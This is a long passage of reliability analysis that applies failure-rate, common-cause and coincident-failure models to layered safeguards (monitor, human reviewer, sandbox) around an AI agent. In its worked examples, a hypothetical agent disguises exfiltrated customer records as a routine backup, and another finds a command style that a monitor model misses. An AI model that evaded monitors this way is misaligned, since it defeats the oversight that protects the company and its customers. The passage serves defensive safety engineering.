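Lundteigen and Rausand derive both results in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*. With λ = 1 a year and monthly tests, each layer is down about 4% of the time, and both are down together about 0.2% of the time. With quarterly tests, the figures are about 12% and 1.7%.

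Multiplying the two separate averages would give (λτ)²/4, which is too low. Although the layers fail independently, each is most likely to be down just before a test, and simultaneous tests make those periods coincide. *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023), an industry guide from the 61508 Association, includes a correction for this error. The group also found that staggering tests brings considerable benefits "on paper" in systems with more layers. For two layers, moving one test to the middle of the other's interval lowers the average to 5(λτ)²/24, a 37.5% reduction with the same number of tests.

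A Markov chain can represent periodic testing as a constant repair rate. If tests are τ apart, a latent failure waits τ/2 on average before a test finds it, so the equivalent repair rate is 2/τ. MathPages' *Markov Modeling for Reliability* checks this on a system with one monitored unit and one that an operator inspects every 1,000 hours. The approximation gives 5.79 system failures per ten million hours, and the exact calculation gives an average of 5.75, with a hazard that climbs until each inspection and then drops. By the same conversion, a company that tests every two months and repairs immediately gets roughly the same protection as one with instant alarms and repairs that take a month. The average doesn't show that the hazard is lowest just after a test, which is when an operator would do well to schedule anything risky.

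These formulas give the probability that a layer is down when a demand arrives. Multiplying that probability by the demand rate gives the rate of incidents. The result is most reliable when demands are rare. Lundteigen and Rausand recommend average unavailability for systems that face fewer than one demand a year, because a demand can also reveal a failure. In the running example, with about two demands a month, a dead monitor should be discovered within weeks if somebody investigates each near miss. But if the layers act in sequence, the sandbox receives only the commands that both the monitor and the reviewer have let through. The better those two perform, the longer a broken sandbox can go unnoticed. Deliberate tests are therefore most useful on the last layer, which is used least in ordinary operation.

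A test may also miss some kinds of failure. Suppose a monthly test catches nine of the ten ways a layer can fail. Failures of the tenth kind occur at a rate of 0.1 a year and accumulate, as they would in a system without repair. They add about 5% to the average unavailability in the first year, slightly more than all the failures the test does catch, and about 14% in the second. The 61508 Association notes that limited test coverage has become a concern, especially for regulators. It seems a serious concern for AI monitors too, because a company can test a monitor only with the kinds of harmful command it has thought of. A monitor that has stopped recognising some other kind will still pass every month.

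In the extreme case, no test for the partial failure exists. MathPages describes units protected against a threat such as lightning, where a failed protector can go unnoticed until lightning strikes and the unit fails. In this model, the failure can be found earlier only during ordinary repairs to the unit, when a mechanic also checks the protector.

Repairs can remove protection. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate the effect for a pair of units that are tested yearly, each fail at a rate of one per million hours, and take a month to repair. Hidden failures leave the system unprotected for 0.0026% of the time. If the operator disconnects both units whenever one needs repair, the planned outages add 0.146%, which is 57 times as much. Disconnecting only the faulty unit removes nearly all of this extra risk, and stopping the equipment during the repair removes the rest. In the running example,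 the company would stop the equipment by suspending the agent until engineers have restored the monitor.

### Layers that every demand tests afresh

A monitor can be running normally and still miss a harmful command. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd*, a chapter on software in safety systems, distinguishes this from being out of service. A program that has hung is unavailable until somebody resets it, whereas one that starts normally but computes the wrong result has failed only on that demand. The chapter treats these single-demand failures as *Bernoulli trials*, independent attempts with the same probability of failure each time.

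A layer that is out of service for a fraction u of the time and misses a fraction p of demands when working fails on u + (1 − u)p of all demands. For example, a monitor that is down 4% of the time and misses 10% of harmful commands when it is up lets through 13.6% of them. More frequent tests could reduce the downtime but would not change the 10% miss rate.

Suppose now that the layers never go out of service. Demands arrive at a constant rate d, and layer i fails on any one of them with probability pᵢ. A serious incident requires all k layers to fail on the same demand, so incidents arrive at the rate

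h = d × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

None of these quantities depends on how long the system has run, so the hazard is constant. With 24 demands a year and three layers that each fail on 10% of them, one demand in 1,000 ends in an incident. The hazard is therefore 0.024 a year, and the mean wait for an incident is 42 years. Restarting the agent every evening with freshly checked layers would lower the hazard if failures accumulated, but it has no effect here.

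At least one of the three layers fails on a fraction 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 of demands. All three fail on 0.001 of demands, causing an incident. The remaining 0.270 are near misses, so there are on average 270 near misses for every incident. One layer fails in 243 of them, and two layers fail in the other 27.

Average numbers suggest more regularity than there is. Leave aside the demands on which every layer works. Each remaining event is either a near miss or the incident, and it is the incident with probability r = 0.001/0.271 = 1/271, whatever came before. The number N of near misses before the first incident therefore has a *geometric distribution*:

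P(N = n) = (1 − r)ⁿ r

The geometric count of near misses before the incident has a mean of (1 − r)/r, which is 270, and a standard deviation of about 270. The count has roughly a 10% chance of being below 28 and a 10% chance of being above 620. In the gamma model with three layers, exactly two partial failures always come before the incident. The geometric distribution is also memoryless, so a company that has already had 270 near misses without an incident should expect another 270 on average.

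The figure of 270 assumes that the company can see how every layer would have handled every demand. If the monitor stops a command before it reaches the reviewer, nobody learns whether the reviewer would have caught it. The company then records a near miss only when the monitor fails, so it counts 99 per incident instead of 270, although the risk is the same. The ratio also changes as safeguards improve. Halving each layer's failure probability to 5% cuts near misses by almost half but incidents by seven-eighths, which raises the ratio from 270 to 1,140. A company therefore cannot use another company's ratio to estimate its own incident rate from its near misses.

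If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of getting through all three layers, an agent that tries ten times in a row has about a 1% chance of getting through at least once. An analyst who counts the ten attempts as one demand has to use the 1% figure.

### Progress towards an incident and evidence about its rate

When a failed layer stays failed until it is repaired, losing the monitor makes an incident more likely in the meantime, because fewer other things have to go wrong. When every demand tests the layers afresh, a near miss doesn't change them, and the chance of an incident on the next demand stays at 0.1%. The near miss may still change the company's estimate of that chance. If the company thought its monitor missed one harmful command in a hundred and then logs four misses in a month, it should conclude that the risk had always been higher than it thought.

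If a layer is down, the company should suspend the agent or limit what it can do until the layer works again. If the layers are working but are less accurate than the company believed, waiting won't help, and the company has to improve them, add another or accept the risk.

A log of near misses may not show which situation the company is in. Statisticians had this problem when studying people who have repeated accidents. Kemp and Kemp (2005), in *Accident Proneness*, review five explanations, among them true contagion, where one accident changes the chance of the next, and apparent contagion, where the counts only look as if it did. They note that more than one model can produce the same distribution of accident counts, and that attempts to identify the right model in order to reduce accidents have been largely ineffective.

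A short calculation shows how complete the overlap can be. Suppose that near misses really do make further near misses more likely, perhaps because outsiders copy whatever almost worked, and that after n near misses in t years the rate is

(a + n)/(b + t)

for some constants a and b. Mathematicians call this a Pólya process. Now suppose instead that the rate never changes but nobody knows it, and that before any data arrive the plausible values follow a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b. After n near misses in t years, the expected rate is again (a + n)/(b + t). With a = 3 and b = 0.5, which are invented values, both companies expect 6 near misses a year at the outset and 10 a year after a first year with 12. The two processes give every possible sequence of dates the same probability, so one company's log cannot separate them, however long it is. Rockhold and Kilpatrick ran into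 the same limit with counts of illness, where their methods could not distinguish a Pólya process from fixed differences in proneness.

A company can do better by examining the layers. It can give a software monitor the same command fifty times in a test environment. If the monitor misses the command every time, the fault is lasting, but if it misses only twice, the original miss was mostly bad luck. Engineers cannot repeat this test on a human reviewer, who will remember the command.

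### Four harder examples

A disabled monitor is the simplest of the four. Every demand meets one fewer layer until somebody restores the monitor, so the risk depends on how long that takes. If disabling it raises an alarm, the repair model fits. Otherwise, the failure is latent, and its duration depends on the interval between tests.

A leaked credential, such as a password or an access key that lets its holder through a layer, also persists, but it is harder to find. The key still works normally for its owner, so a test of the layer will pass. Many organisations replace keys on a schedule, which repairs a leak even if nobody has noticed it. If the company replaces a key every τ, a leaked one stays usable for τ/2 on average. The Markov chain may still be too optimistic, because an intruder who used the key to create a second account still has access after the key is replaced. The system then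 never returns to state 0, even though the log records a repair.

A one-off misjudgement by a reviewer normally lasts for a single demand. If the reviewer approves a harmful command and the sandbox blocks it, there is nothing to repair, and the company has learned a little about how often its reviewer errs. But fatigue can make a reviewer unreliable for a whole shift, so that misses come in clusters. And if the approved command opens the sandbox's network access for later sessions, a momentary mistake disables another layer until somebody closes that access.

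A flaw present in every copy of a model is the hardest to classify, because the flaw is permanent but its effects can look random. Suppose that the company's monitor is a language model that fails to recognise harmful commands written in a certain style, and that 5% of harmful commands are in that style. As long as the style of each command is unrelated to that of earlier ones, the monitor behaves like a layer with a fresh 5% chance of failure each time. A near miss then reveals the flaw without making it worse. But the same command will get past the monitor again, and past every other copy of it. If an agent that keeps retrying finds the style by accident, or an outsider sees which attempt succeeded, the share of harmful commands in that style can rise from 5% towards 100%. The near miss has then made an incident more likely, although the monitor has not changed. Adding a second copy of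 the same model as another layer would not help, since it would miss the same commands.

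## How a shared cause changes the hazard rate

Suppose an engineer at the company in the running example sends a faulty configuration file to all its security tools. Within a minute, the monitor stops flagging transfers, the reviewer's screen cuts long commands short, and the sandbox accepts connections to outside addresses. This cannot happen in the gamma model, where layers fail one at a time and a system with three layers always has two partial failures before an incident. Fast repairs would not have helped, because no layer was broken before the file broke all three.

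Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which two or more components fail within a short time from a single cause. Ma and Kvarfordt (2022) point out in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* that risk assessments of nuclear power plants generally find that such failures contribute significantly to the loss of safety systems, even though they are a small minority of all failures. Independent failures of several reliable layers coincide so rarely that even a rare shared cause can easily account for most of the risk.

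### Shocks that hit several layers

Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin proposed the standard model of shared causes in 1967. In their model a component fails only when a shock hits it, and each kind of shock arrives as its own Poisson process. With two layers there are three kinds. One destroys the first layer and arrives at rate λ₁, another destroys the second at rate λ₂, and the third destroys both at rate λ₁₂. The first layer lasts beyond time s and the second beyond time t if no shock of the first kind has arrived by s, none of the second kind by t, and none of the third kind by the later of the two times:

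P(T₁ > s, T₂ > t) = e^(−λ₁s − λ₂t − λ₁₂ max(s, t))

Setting t to zero leaves e^(−(λ₁ + λ₁₂)s), an ordinary exponential distribution. Each layer, taken alone, therefore has a constant failure rate, and nobody can tell from one layer's log how much of that rate comes from shocks that also hit the other layer.

Comparing how long two layers last is a poor way to detect a shared cause of failure. Suppose λ₁ and λ₂ are 0.95 a year and λ₁₂ is 0.05, invented values that give each layer a total failure rate of one a year. The correlation between the two lifetimes is λ₁₂/(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₁₂), or 2.6%, and an analyst would need several thousand pairs of lifetimes to distinguish it from zero. Yet the chance of losing both layers on the first day is 0.014%, about 19 times the chance for independent layers with the same total failure rates. The dates of the failures are more useful than the correlation, because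 independent layers almost never fail in the same minute and a single case is strong evidence of a shared shock.

With more layers, a shock can hit any combination of them. The company's monitor and reviewer might read the same command log, so a fault in the log would make both fail but leave the sandbox working. Three layers allow seven kinds of shock: one for each layer, one for each of the three pairs, and one for all three together. Ten layers allow 1,023. Hardly any organisation has the data to estimate so many rates, so engineers use simpler models. The *beta-factor model* includes only shocks that hit one layer and shocks that hit all of them. The *beta factor*, β, is the fraction of failures that come from shocks to all the layers.

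### A hazard rate that starts above zero

In the gamma model, failures arrive at rate λ. If each one has a chance β of defeating every layer, the stream splits into two independent Poisson processes, with shared failures at rate βλ and single-layer failures at rate (1 − β)λ. The company gets through to time t without an incident if no shared failure has arrived and fewer than k single-layer failures have. The survival function is the product of those two probabilities:

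S(t) = e^(−βλt) × e^(−(1 − β)λt) [1 + (1 − β)λt + … + ((1 − β)λt)^(k − 1)/(k − 1)!]

When survival probabilities multiply, hazard rates add, so

h(t) = βλ + h_k(t)

where h_k(t) is the gamma hazard with (1 − β)λ in place of λ. The gamma part still starts at zero for two or more layers, but the total now starts at βλ.

With invented values of k = 3, λ = 1 a year and β = 0.05, including shared causes raises the chance of an incident in the first three months from 0.2% to 1.4%. In the first month alone, the chance rises from 0.009% to 0.42%, nearly 50 times as high. Over five years it rises only from 87.5% to 88.5%, because three separate failures have probably happened by then anyway. Shared causes account for most of the risk during roughly the first nine months, when the simple gamma model predicts the least risk.

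With three independent layers, doubling a short period multiplies the risk of a serious incident by about eight. When shared failures dominate, doubling the period only doubles the risk, because they arrive at a constant rate. An early period without a serious incident is therefore slightly stronger evidence than under the gamma model, but it is mainly evidence against a high rate of shared failures and hardly any evidence against a high rate of single-layer failures.

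### The limit on what extra layers can add

The mean time to the incident follows from counting failures. The system always has a first failure. It needs a second only if the first hit a single layer, which has probability 1 − β, and a third only if the first two both did, which has probability (1 − β)². The failures are 1/λ apart on average, so the mean is

[1 + (1 − β) + … + (1 − β)^(k − 1)]/λ = [1 − (1 − β)^k]/(βλ)

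The mean cannot exceed 1/(βλ), the average wait for a shared failure, however large k becomes. With one failure a year and β = 0.05, this limit is 20 years.

| Layers | Mean time, no shared causes | Mean time, β = 0.05 | Three-month risk, no shared causes | Three-month risk, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 22% | 22% |
| 2 | 2 years | 1.95 years | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 3 years | 2.9 years | 0.2% | 1.4% |
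| 5 | 5 years | 4.5 years | 0.0007% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 10 years | 8.0 years | below one in a trillion | 1.2% |
| 20 | 20 years | 12.8 years | far smaller still | 1.2% |

Adding layers stops reducing the three-month risk much sooner than it stops raising the mean time. Beyond the third or fourth layer, the three-month risk stays at about 1.2%. If a company has three layers and can make only one improvement, adding a fourth layer lowers this risk from 1.4% to 1.25%, whereas halving β lowers it to 0.8%. But the fourth layer does more for the mean time, raising it from 2.9 to 3.7 years, while halving β adds less than a month. A company that will replace the whole system within a year should worry about the early risk, and therefore about what its layers have in common.

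Extra layers also do not make it more likely that a partial failure will give warning before an incident. An incident comes without warning exactly when the first failure is a shared one, and the chance of that is β however many layers the system has. With three layers and β = 0.05, 5% of incidents come without warning, just under 5% follow one partial failure, and about 90% follow two. Adding layers increases the number of warnings only for incidents that already have at least one.

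### Repair and shared causes

Repair suffers from the same ceiling. For two layers with one on standby and a repair rate of μ, the Markov chain needs one change: from the state in which both layers are sound, a fraction β of failures now lead straight to the incident. The mean time becomes

m₀ = [μ + (2 − β)λ]/[λ(λ + βμ)]

With λ = 1 a year, β = 0.05 cuts the mean from 14 years to 8.7 when repairs take a month, from 54 years to 15 when they take a week, and from 367 years to 19 when they take a day. For three running layers with one-day repairs, the calculated mean falls from about 45,000 years to about 20 if 5% of each layer's failures also take out the other two.

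Faster repair reduces the number of incidents, but a larger share of those that remain happen when the system has no known fault. Both layers are working just before 41% of incidents when repairs take a month, and just before 95% when repairs take a day. Even so, the share of incidents with no earlier partial failure is still 5%. Under fast repair, most incidents follow partial failures that the company repaired long before and that had nothing to do with the cause.

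The ceiling of 20 years applies if an incident follows a shared failure immediately. In the running example, though, a harmful command comes only about twice a month, so the company has about two weeks on average to discover that every layer is down. If an alarm allows it to suspend the agent after a day on average, the next harmful command arrives first only 6% of the time, and the ceiling rises to about 320 years. The alarm has to work independently of the layers. Halting the agent whenever it loses contact with the monitor would achieve much the same for crashes and network faults, but not for the faulty configuration file, because every tool still seems to be running after that failure. Latent shared failures therefore deserve most of the effort.

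### Other ways for failures to cluster

Layers can be dependent even if no shock hits two of them, for example when they all share an unknown failure rate. Suppose one team maintains the monitor, the reviewer's tools and the sandbox, and the company can't tell whether the team is careful or careless. Failures arrive at 0.5 a year if the team is careful and 1.5 a year if it is careless. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected rate is 1 a year. Given the true rate, the failures are independent.

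With three layers, the early risk is proportional to λ³, and the average of the two cubes is (0.125 + 3.375)/2 = 1.75. The early risk is therefore 1.75 times what it would be if the company knew that the rate was 1. For two layers the factor is 1.25, and for ten it is about 29. The more layers a system has, the more its early risk depends on the chance that the rate is high. The mean time to the incident also rises, from 3 years to 4, because the incident would take six years on average with a careful team and two years with a careless one. An operator who tracked only the mean would think the uncertainty made the system safer.

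In this model, the company can learn about the other layers from a partial failure in one, even though the layers are not physically connected, because the same team looks after all of them. One failure in the first three months raises the expected failure rate from 1 to 1.2 a year, while three months without a failure lowers it to 0.94.

Under *load-sharing*, one failure directly raises the rate of the next. In the usual example, two pumps split a flow, and when one fails the other has to carry all of it. In the running example, a reviewer who knows that the monitor is down may have to read every command in full, and by the afternoon may be approving them from habit. Suppose each failure doubles the rate, so the three stages have rates of 1, 2 and 4 a year. The early risk is about eight times higher because it depends on the product of the rates. The first failure still takes a year on average,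 but the average time from it to the incident falls from two years to nine months.

The table sets these mechanisms side by side for three layers without repair. The numbers are invented.

| How failures arrive | Hazard at the start | Risk in the first month | In three months | In a year | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, at one a year | 0 | 0.009% | 0.2% | 8.0% | 3 years |
| One in twenty defeats every layer | 0.05 a year | 0.42% | 1.4% | 11.7% | 2.9 years |
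| At an unknown rate of 0.5 or 1.5 a year | 0 | 0.015% | 0.35% | 10.3% | 4 years |
| Each failure doubles the next rate | 0 | 0.07% | 1.4% | 28.4% | 1.75 years |

Shared shocks and load-sharing produce the same three-month risk here, but they need different remedies. Load-sharing always gives warning, and prompt repair works well against it. With two layers, a doubled second rate and repairs that take a week, the mean time is 27.5 years, half the figure without load-sharing. It keeps growing as repairs get faster, whereas shared shocks hold the mean below 20 years however fast the repairs are. If the company has seen one layer fail soon after another, it should find out whether the first failure strained the second or something else damaged both.

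The analysis so far covers layers that break. Two working layers can also misjudge the same command because it is difficult for both to assess. Their errors on that single demand are then dependent, and modeling this requires different mathematics.

### Estimating β

The obvious estimate of β is the number of failures that took out every layer, divided by the number of all failures. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, give the general version, which US nuclear risk models use. In a group of m components, let n_j be the number of failure events in which exactly j components failed from the same cause. The *alpha factor* for k components is

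α_k = n_k/(n₁ + n₂ + … + n_m)

For a pair of components, α₂ is the fraction of failure events in which both fail. The β in the gamma calculations above is the alpha factor for the whole group, assuming that the alpha factors for events in which more than one but not all components fail are zero.

Engineers also use β for the shared fraction of a single component's failures. Suppose a log for three running layers lists 100 failures, five of which took out all three. The alpha factor is 5%. But each layer was involved in all five shared failures and about 32 of the other 95, so shared causes account for 13.6% of its failures. A company that put one figure into a formula meant for the other would be wrong by a factor of nearly three.

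The *multiple Greek letter* model breaks the shared fraction into steps. β is the chance that a failure involves at least one other component, γ (gamma, unrelated to the gamma distribution) is the chance that it then involves at least a third, and δ (delta) is the chance that it then involves at least a fourth. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start in groups of four, Ma and Kvarfordt estimate β at 1.09%, γ at 46.5% and δ at 40.8%. Multiplying the three gives a 0.21% chance that a failure involves all four pumps. The simple beta-factor model in effect sets γ and δ to 1, which would put that chance at 1.09%, about five times as high. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* publishes the nuclear results in both forms.

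The calculation also depends on how staff test the equipment. *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* (Degonish, 2026) reports that the standard guidance gives different probability estimates for staggered tests and for tests of the whole group at once. If staff test three pumps on different days and check the other two whenever one fails, they have three chances per cycle, instead of one, to discover a shared fault.

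### What the nuclear data show

Idaho National Laboratory keeps the common-cause database for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its analysts read failure reports from American plants and look for cases where two or more components in the same system failed or deteriorated at about the same time, from a single cause that the whole group was exposed to. The current estimates cover 2006 to 2020.

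Many events are ambiguous, so the analysts divide an event among several outcomes. If a shared cause destroys all three pumps in a group, the event counts fully as a triple failure. If it only degrades them, it might count as 0.81 of a single failure, 0.18 of a double and 0.01 of a triple. The weighted total can therefore be much smaller than the number of events. For standby pumps that stopped after the first hour of running, six common-cause events added up to slightly less than one complete failure of a pair.

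The table gives some of Ma and Kvarfordt's mean estimates. The last two columns show the percentage of failures that disable both components of a pair and the percentage that disable all three of a trio.

| Component and failure | Independent failures | Common-cause events | Both of a pair | All of a trio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor-driven pumps that fail to start | 340 | 4 | 1.1% | 0.51% |
| Standby pumps that stop after the first hour | 95 | 6 | 2.0% | 0.49% |
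| Emergency diesel generators that fail to start | 153 | 1 | 0.83% | 0.27% |
| Emergency diesel generators that stop running | 182 | 3 | 1.4% | 0.35% |
| 480-volt circuit breakers that fail to open | 14 | 0 | 1.3% | 0.38% |

The circuit breakers have a value above 1% without a single common-cause event because the analysts start from a generic estimate, based on all components from 1997 to 2015, and update it with each component's own record. The generic value is about 2% for a pair and 0.5% for a trio. For pairs it carries the weight of 0.47 shared failures and 22.4 others. Adding the diesel generators' one shared failure to start and 153.4 independent ones gives

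(0.47 + 1)/(0.47 + 22.4 + 1 + 153.4) = 0.83%

The highest values belong to travelling screens, the moving meshes that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water. When extreme environmental conditions clog one screen, there is a 15% chance that they clog both screens in a pair and a 6% chance that they clog all three in a trio, because all the screens filter the same water. The invented β of 5% for three layers is about ten times the generic nuclear value but within the range for real equipment. With the generic value, the three-month risk in the example would be 0.33% instead of 1.4%, and the ceiling on the mean time would be over 200 years.

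These percentages can change over time. The generic value for a pair was 4% in data from 1991 to 2005, twice the later figure. Plants reported 164 common-cause events in the five years from 1997 to 2001 and 13 in the four years from 2017 to 2020.

### Partial groups and scarce events

Critics of the beta-factor model object that a single β cannot represent failures that disable some layers but not all. Of the 405 common-cause events in the nuclear record from 1997 to 2020, only 69, or 17%, were complete failures of every component in the group. An analyst with one β must either leave out the others or treat them as complete.

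In the generic nuclear data, 1.4% of failures disable exactly two components of a trio and 0.47% disable all three. If three layers fail in these proportions at a total rate of one failure a year, the chance of an incident in the first month is 0.057%. The estimate falls to 0.048% if the model counts only the shared failures that disable all three layers, and rises to 0.17% if it treats every shared failure as complete. Assuming that layers fail independently gives 0.009%. A single β can therefore overstate the first month's risk about threefold, while leaving out shared causes understates it sixfold. The alpha-factor and multiple Greek letter models avoid both errors if their extra parameters can be estimated.

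That is the harder objection, because the estimates rest on very few events. The diesel generators had one shared failure to start in those 15 years, which gave an estimate of 0.83%, with a 90% interval from 0.09% to 2.2%. The same formula would have given 0.27% with no shared failures and 1.4% with two. For turbine-driven pumps in one emergency cooling system, only five plants had two or more such pumps, and they recorded no common-cause events and at most one independent failure, so the published values for those pumps are practically the generic ones. Ma and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as events become rarer, and think a new method may be needed. The next update, planned for 2026, will use data from 2011 to 2025 and so will drop five of the years with more events.

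Plant operators have complained that the alpha-factor model ignores causes. When regulators review a particular failure, they ask how likely the same problem was to disable the backup too, and an average over all causes can be a poor answer. Idaho National Laboratory therefore calculated separate values for each type of cause. For a pair of motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the overall value is 1.07%, compared with 1.5% for design faults, 1.9% for human error and 3.5% for environmental causes. The NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* attributes significant uncertainty in event assessments to current methods, which in some cases may overestimate the potential for common-cause failure.

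Splitting the data by cause makes each group of events smaller and means pooling pumps with valves and strainers. Ma and colleagues consider pooling different components worse than averaging over causes. They prefer generic starting values for each type of component, which are two to three times higher than the overall values for strainers and 40% to 70% lower for pumps and generators. This seems right for routine estimates, but after a particular failure, the cause is often the most useful information. If the company's monitor fails because a software update changed the format of the command log, the company should check the reviewer's screen that afternoon, whatever the average β is.

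Digital equipment adds a complication that Liu and Ma (2026), in *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, list among the new challenges for nuclear plants. Ma and colleagues separate two cases. In the first, redundant copies of a program may fail together, which is an ordinary common-cause failure. In the second, one digital fault may disable several different systems that depend on the same equipment, and analysts should model that dependence directly. If the company's monitor and sandbox run on one server, the server should appear in the calculation as a component with its own failure rate, while the beta factor covers connections that nobody has identified.

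A company is unlikely to learn its β from its own log. Suppose it has recorded 30 layer failures, none of them shared. At the 95% confidence level, β could still be as high as 9.5%. To show that β is below 1%, the company would need 299 failures without a shared one, which would take about 300 years at one failure a year.

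## Why different safeguards fail on the same case

Suppose the agent in the running example copies customer records into a file named like a test log and uploads it to a cloud service that the company also uses for backups. All three layers are working. The monitor classifies the upload as a routine backup, the reviewer sees an ordinary file name and approves it, and the sandbox allows connections to that address. Each layer lets the upload through for much the same reason, which is that it resembles routine work.

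The earlier estimate that three layers, each with a 10% miss rate, all fail on one demand in 1,000 comes from multiplying the three rates together. This is correct only if a miss by one layer is unrelated to misses by the others. Software engineers began testing that assumption in the 1980s, when some of them hoped to make aircraft and reactor programs reliable by having several teams each write a version of the same program.

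### Conditional probability and correlation

Let A be the event that the monitor misses a harmful command and B the event that the reviewer misses it. The chance that both miss it is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

where P(B | A) is the chance that the reviewer misses a command that the monitor has already missed. The two layers fail independently if P(B | A) equals P(B), so that knowing about the monitor's miss does not change the odds for the reviewer. If each misses 10% of all harmful commands, but the reviewer misses 40% of those that got past the monitor, then both miss 4% of commands instead of 1%.

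The usual summary of such dependence is the correlation ρ (rho). For two layers that each fail with probability p, it is

ρ = [P(both fail) − p²] / [p(1 − p)]

which rearranges to

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

At ρ = 0 the layers fail independently, and at ρ = 1 they always fail together. A small correlation multiplies joint failures by a larger factor when the layers are good than when they are poor. With ρ = 0.1, two layers that each miss 10% of commands together let 1.9% through, about twice the rate for independent layers. Two layers that each miss 1% together let 0.109% through, 11 times the rate for independent layers. Making each layer ten times better therefore reduces joint failures by a factor of 17, compared with 100 if the layers were independent.

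A low correlation can also be misleading when the layers have different failure rates. Suppose one layer misses 10% of commands, another misses 1%, and the first misses everything the second does. The first layer then adds no protection, yet the correlation is only 0.30, the highest value possible with these failure rates.

With three layers, even knowing every pairwise correlation is not enough to determine how often all three fail together. Suppose each layer misses 10% of commands and each pair misses 1% together, so that every pairwise correlation is zero. The chance that all three miss the same command can still be anywhere from zero, if the third layer always catches what the other two let through, to 1%, if it never does. With 24 such commands a year, the company could expect anything from no incidents to about one every four years.

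In Dung and Mai's example, ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of 10⁻¹⁰ when ρ = 0 and 0.1 when ρ = 1. For values of ρ in between, an analyst needs some account of why the techniques fail together.

### Some cases are harder than others

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave the standard account. They studied *N-version programming*, in which N teams write the same program separately and the system uses the output that most versions produce. Its supporters hoped that programs written independently would fail independently.

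In the model, each version is a random draw from all the programs that programmers might write to a given specification. Let θ(x) be the fraction of those programs that fail on input x. A random version fails on a random input with probability p, the average of θ(x) over the inputs that the system meets in use. Now fix one input x and draw two versions. Because the draws are independent, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

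P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

where E means the average and Var(θ) is the variance of θ, a measure of how much difficulty differs between inputs. A variance cannot be negative, so the versions fail together at least as often as independent ones would. They fail independently only if every input is equally hard. The teams need not copy each other, share an office or attend the same university for this to happen. Comparing this formula with the earlier one gives ρ = Var(θ)/[p(1 − p)], and for k versions the chance that all of them fail is E[θᵏ].

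The same argument applies to layers if x is a harmful command and θ(x) is the chance that a layer lets it through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of harmful commands are hard and get past each layer with probability 0.55, while the other 90% get past each layer with probability 0.05. Each layer then misses 0.055 + 0.045 = 10% of commands overall, as before. All three miss the same command with probability

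0.1 × 0.55³ + 0.9 × 0.05³ = 0.01675

which is 17 times the independent figure of 0.001. With 24 demands a year, the mean wait for an incident falls from 42 years to 2.5.

Each layer filters out the easy commands and passes on the hard ones. Hard commands make up 10% of all harmful commands, 55% of those that get past the monitor and 93% of those that also get past the reviewer. The monitor therefore misses 10% of what it receives, the reviewer 32.5% and the sandbox 51.5%. If the company tested each layer separately on a random sample of harmful commands, it would measure a 10% miss rate for every layer and see no sign of a problem.

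At least one layer fails on 21.9% of demands, and all three fail on 1.7%, so the company can expect about 12 near misses per incident. It could expect 270 if the layers failed independently.

The table compares this example with two others that have the same 10% miss rate and the same pairwise correlation of 0.25.

| How hard the cases are | Two given layers fail together | All three fail | Near misses per incident | All ten of ten layers fail |
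|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally hard (independent layers) | 1% | 0.1% | 270 | one in ten billion |
| 31% get past each layer with probability 0.325, the rest never | 3.25% | 1.06% | 19 | 4 in a million |
| 10% get past with probability 0.55, the rest with 0.05 | 3.25% | 1.68% | 12 | 0.025% |
| 2.7% always get past, the rest with probability 0.075 | 3.25% | 2.74% | 7 | 2.7% |

In the last three rows, the risk with three layers varies by a factor of 2.6 and the risk with ten layers by a factor of several thousand. For a similar reason, Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe software failures, and they used the whole distribution of θ instead. The last row is the single-demand counterpart of the beta factor, since every layer fails at once in a small share of cases. With three layers, the chance of a near miss is 3[p − P(both fail)], which is 20.25%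 in all three of these rows, so they differ only in how often an incident follows.

Even mild variation in difficulty can greatly increase the number of versions needed. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, the average version fails on two inputs in 10,000, no input causes more than a tenth of the versions to fail, and almost 99% of inputs cause no failures. If failures were independent, majority voting among five versions would be enough to bring the failure probability below one in a billion, but with this distribution of difficulty it takes 17.

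Under majority voting, adding versions makes a wrong result more likely on any input that defeats more than half of all possible versions. When any one layer can stop a demand by itself, adding a layer cannot make a joint failure more likely, but it may add little protection. In the worked example, a fourth layer lowers the risk by 45%, whereas one that failed independently would lower it by 90%.

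### Designing layers to fail differently

The model treats all versions as draws from one population, which suits three teams with the same training and the same instructions. A monitor, a human reviewer and a sandbox are less alike. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that come from different methods of development. If θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) are the difficulties of case x for methods A and B, then

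P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative. The layers then fail together less often than independent layers would, so a designer can hope to do better than independence.

In an invented example, half of all harmful commands hide what they send and the other half hide where they send it. A monitor that reads content misses 19% of the commands that hide their content and 1% of the others. A sandbox that checks addresses misses 19% of the commands that hide their destination and 1% of the others. Each misses 10% overall, but only 0.19% of commands (0.19 × 0.01) get past both. At the same 10% miss rate, 1% would get past two independent layers and 1.81% would get past two separately built content monitors. The disguised backup got past both kinds of layer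 because it hid its content and its destination, which no command in this example does.

A pair of layers that mixes methods A and B does at least as well as the average of a pair built entirely with A and a pair built entirely with B. This is because the average of (θ_A − θ_B)² cannot be negative, so E[θ_A θ_B] is at most the average of E[θ_A²] and E[θ_B²]. The mixed pair can still do worse than two layers built with the better method if the other method is poor enough.

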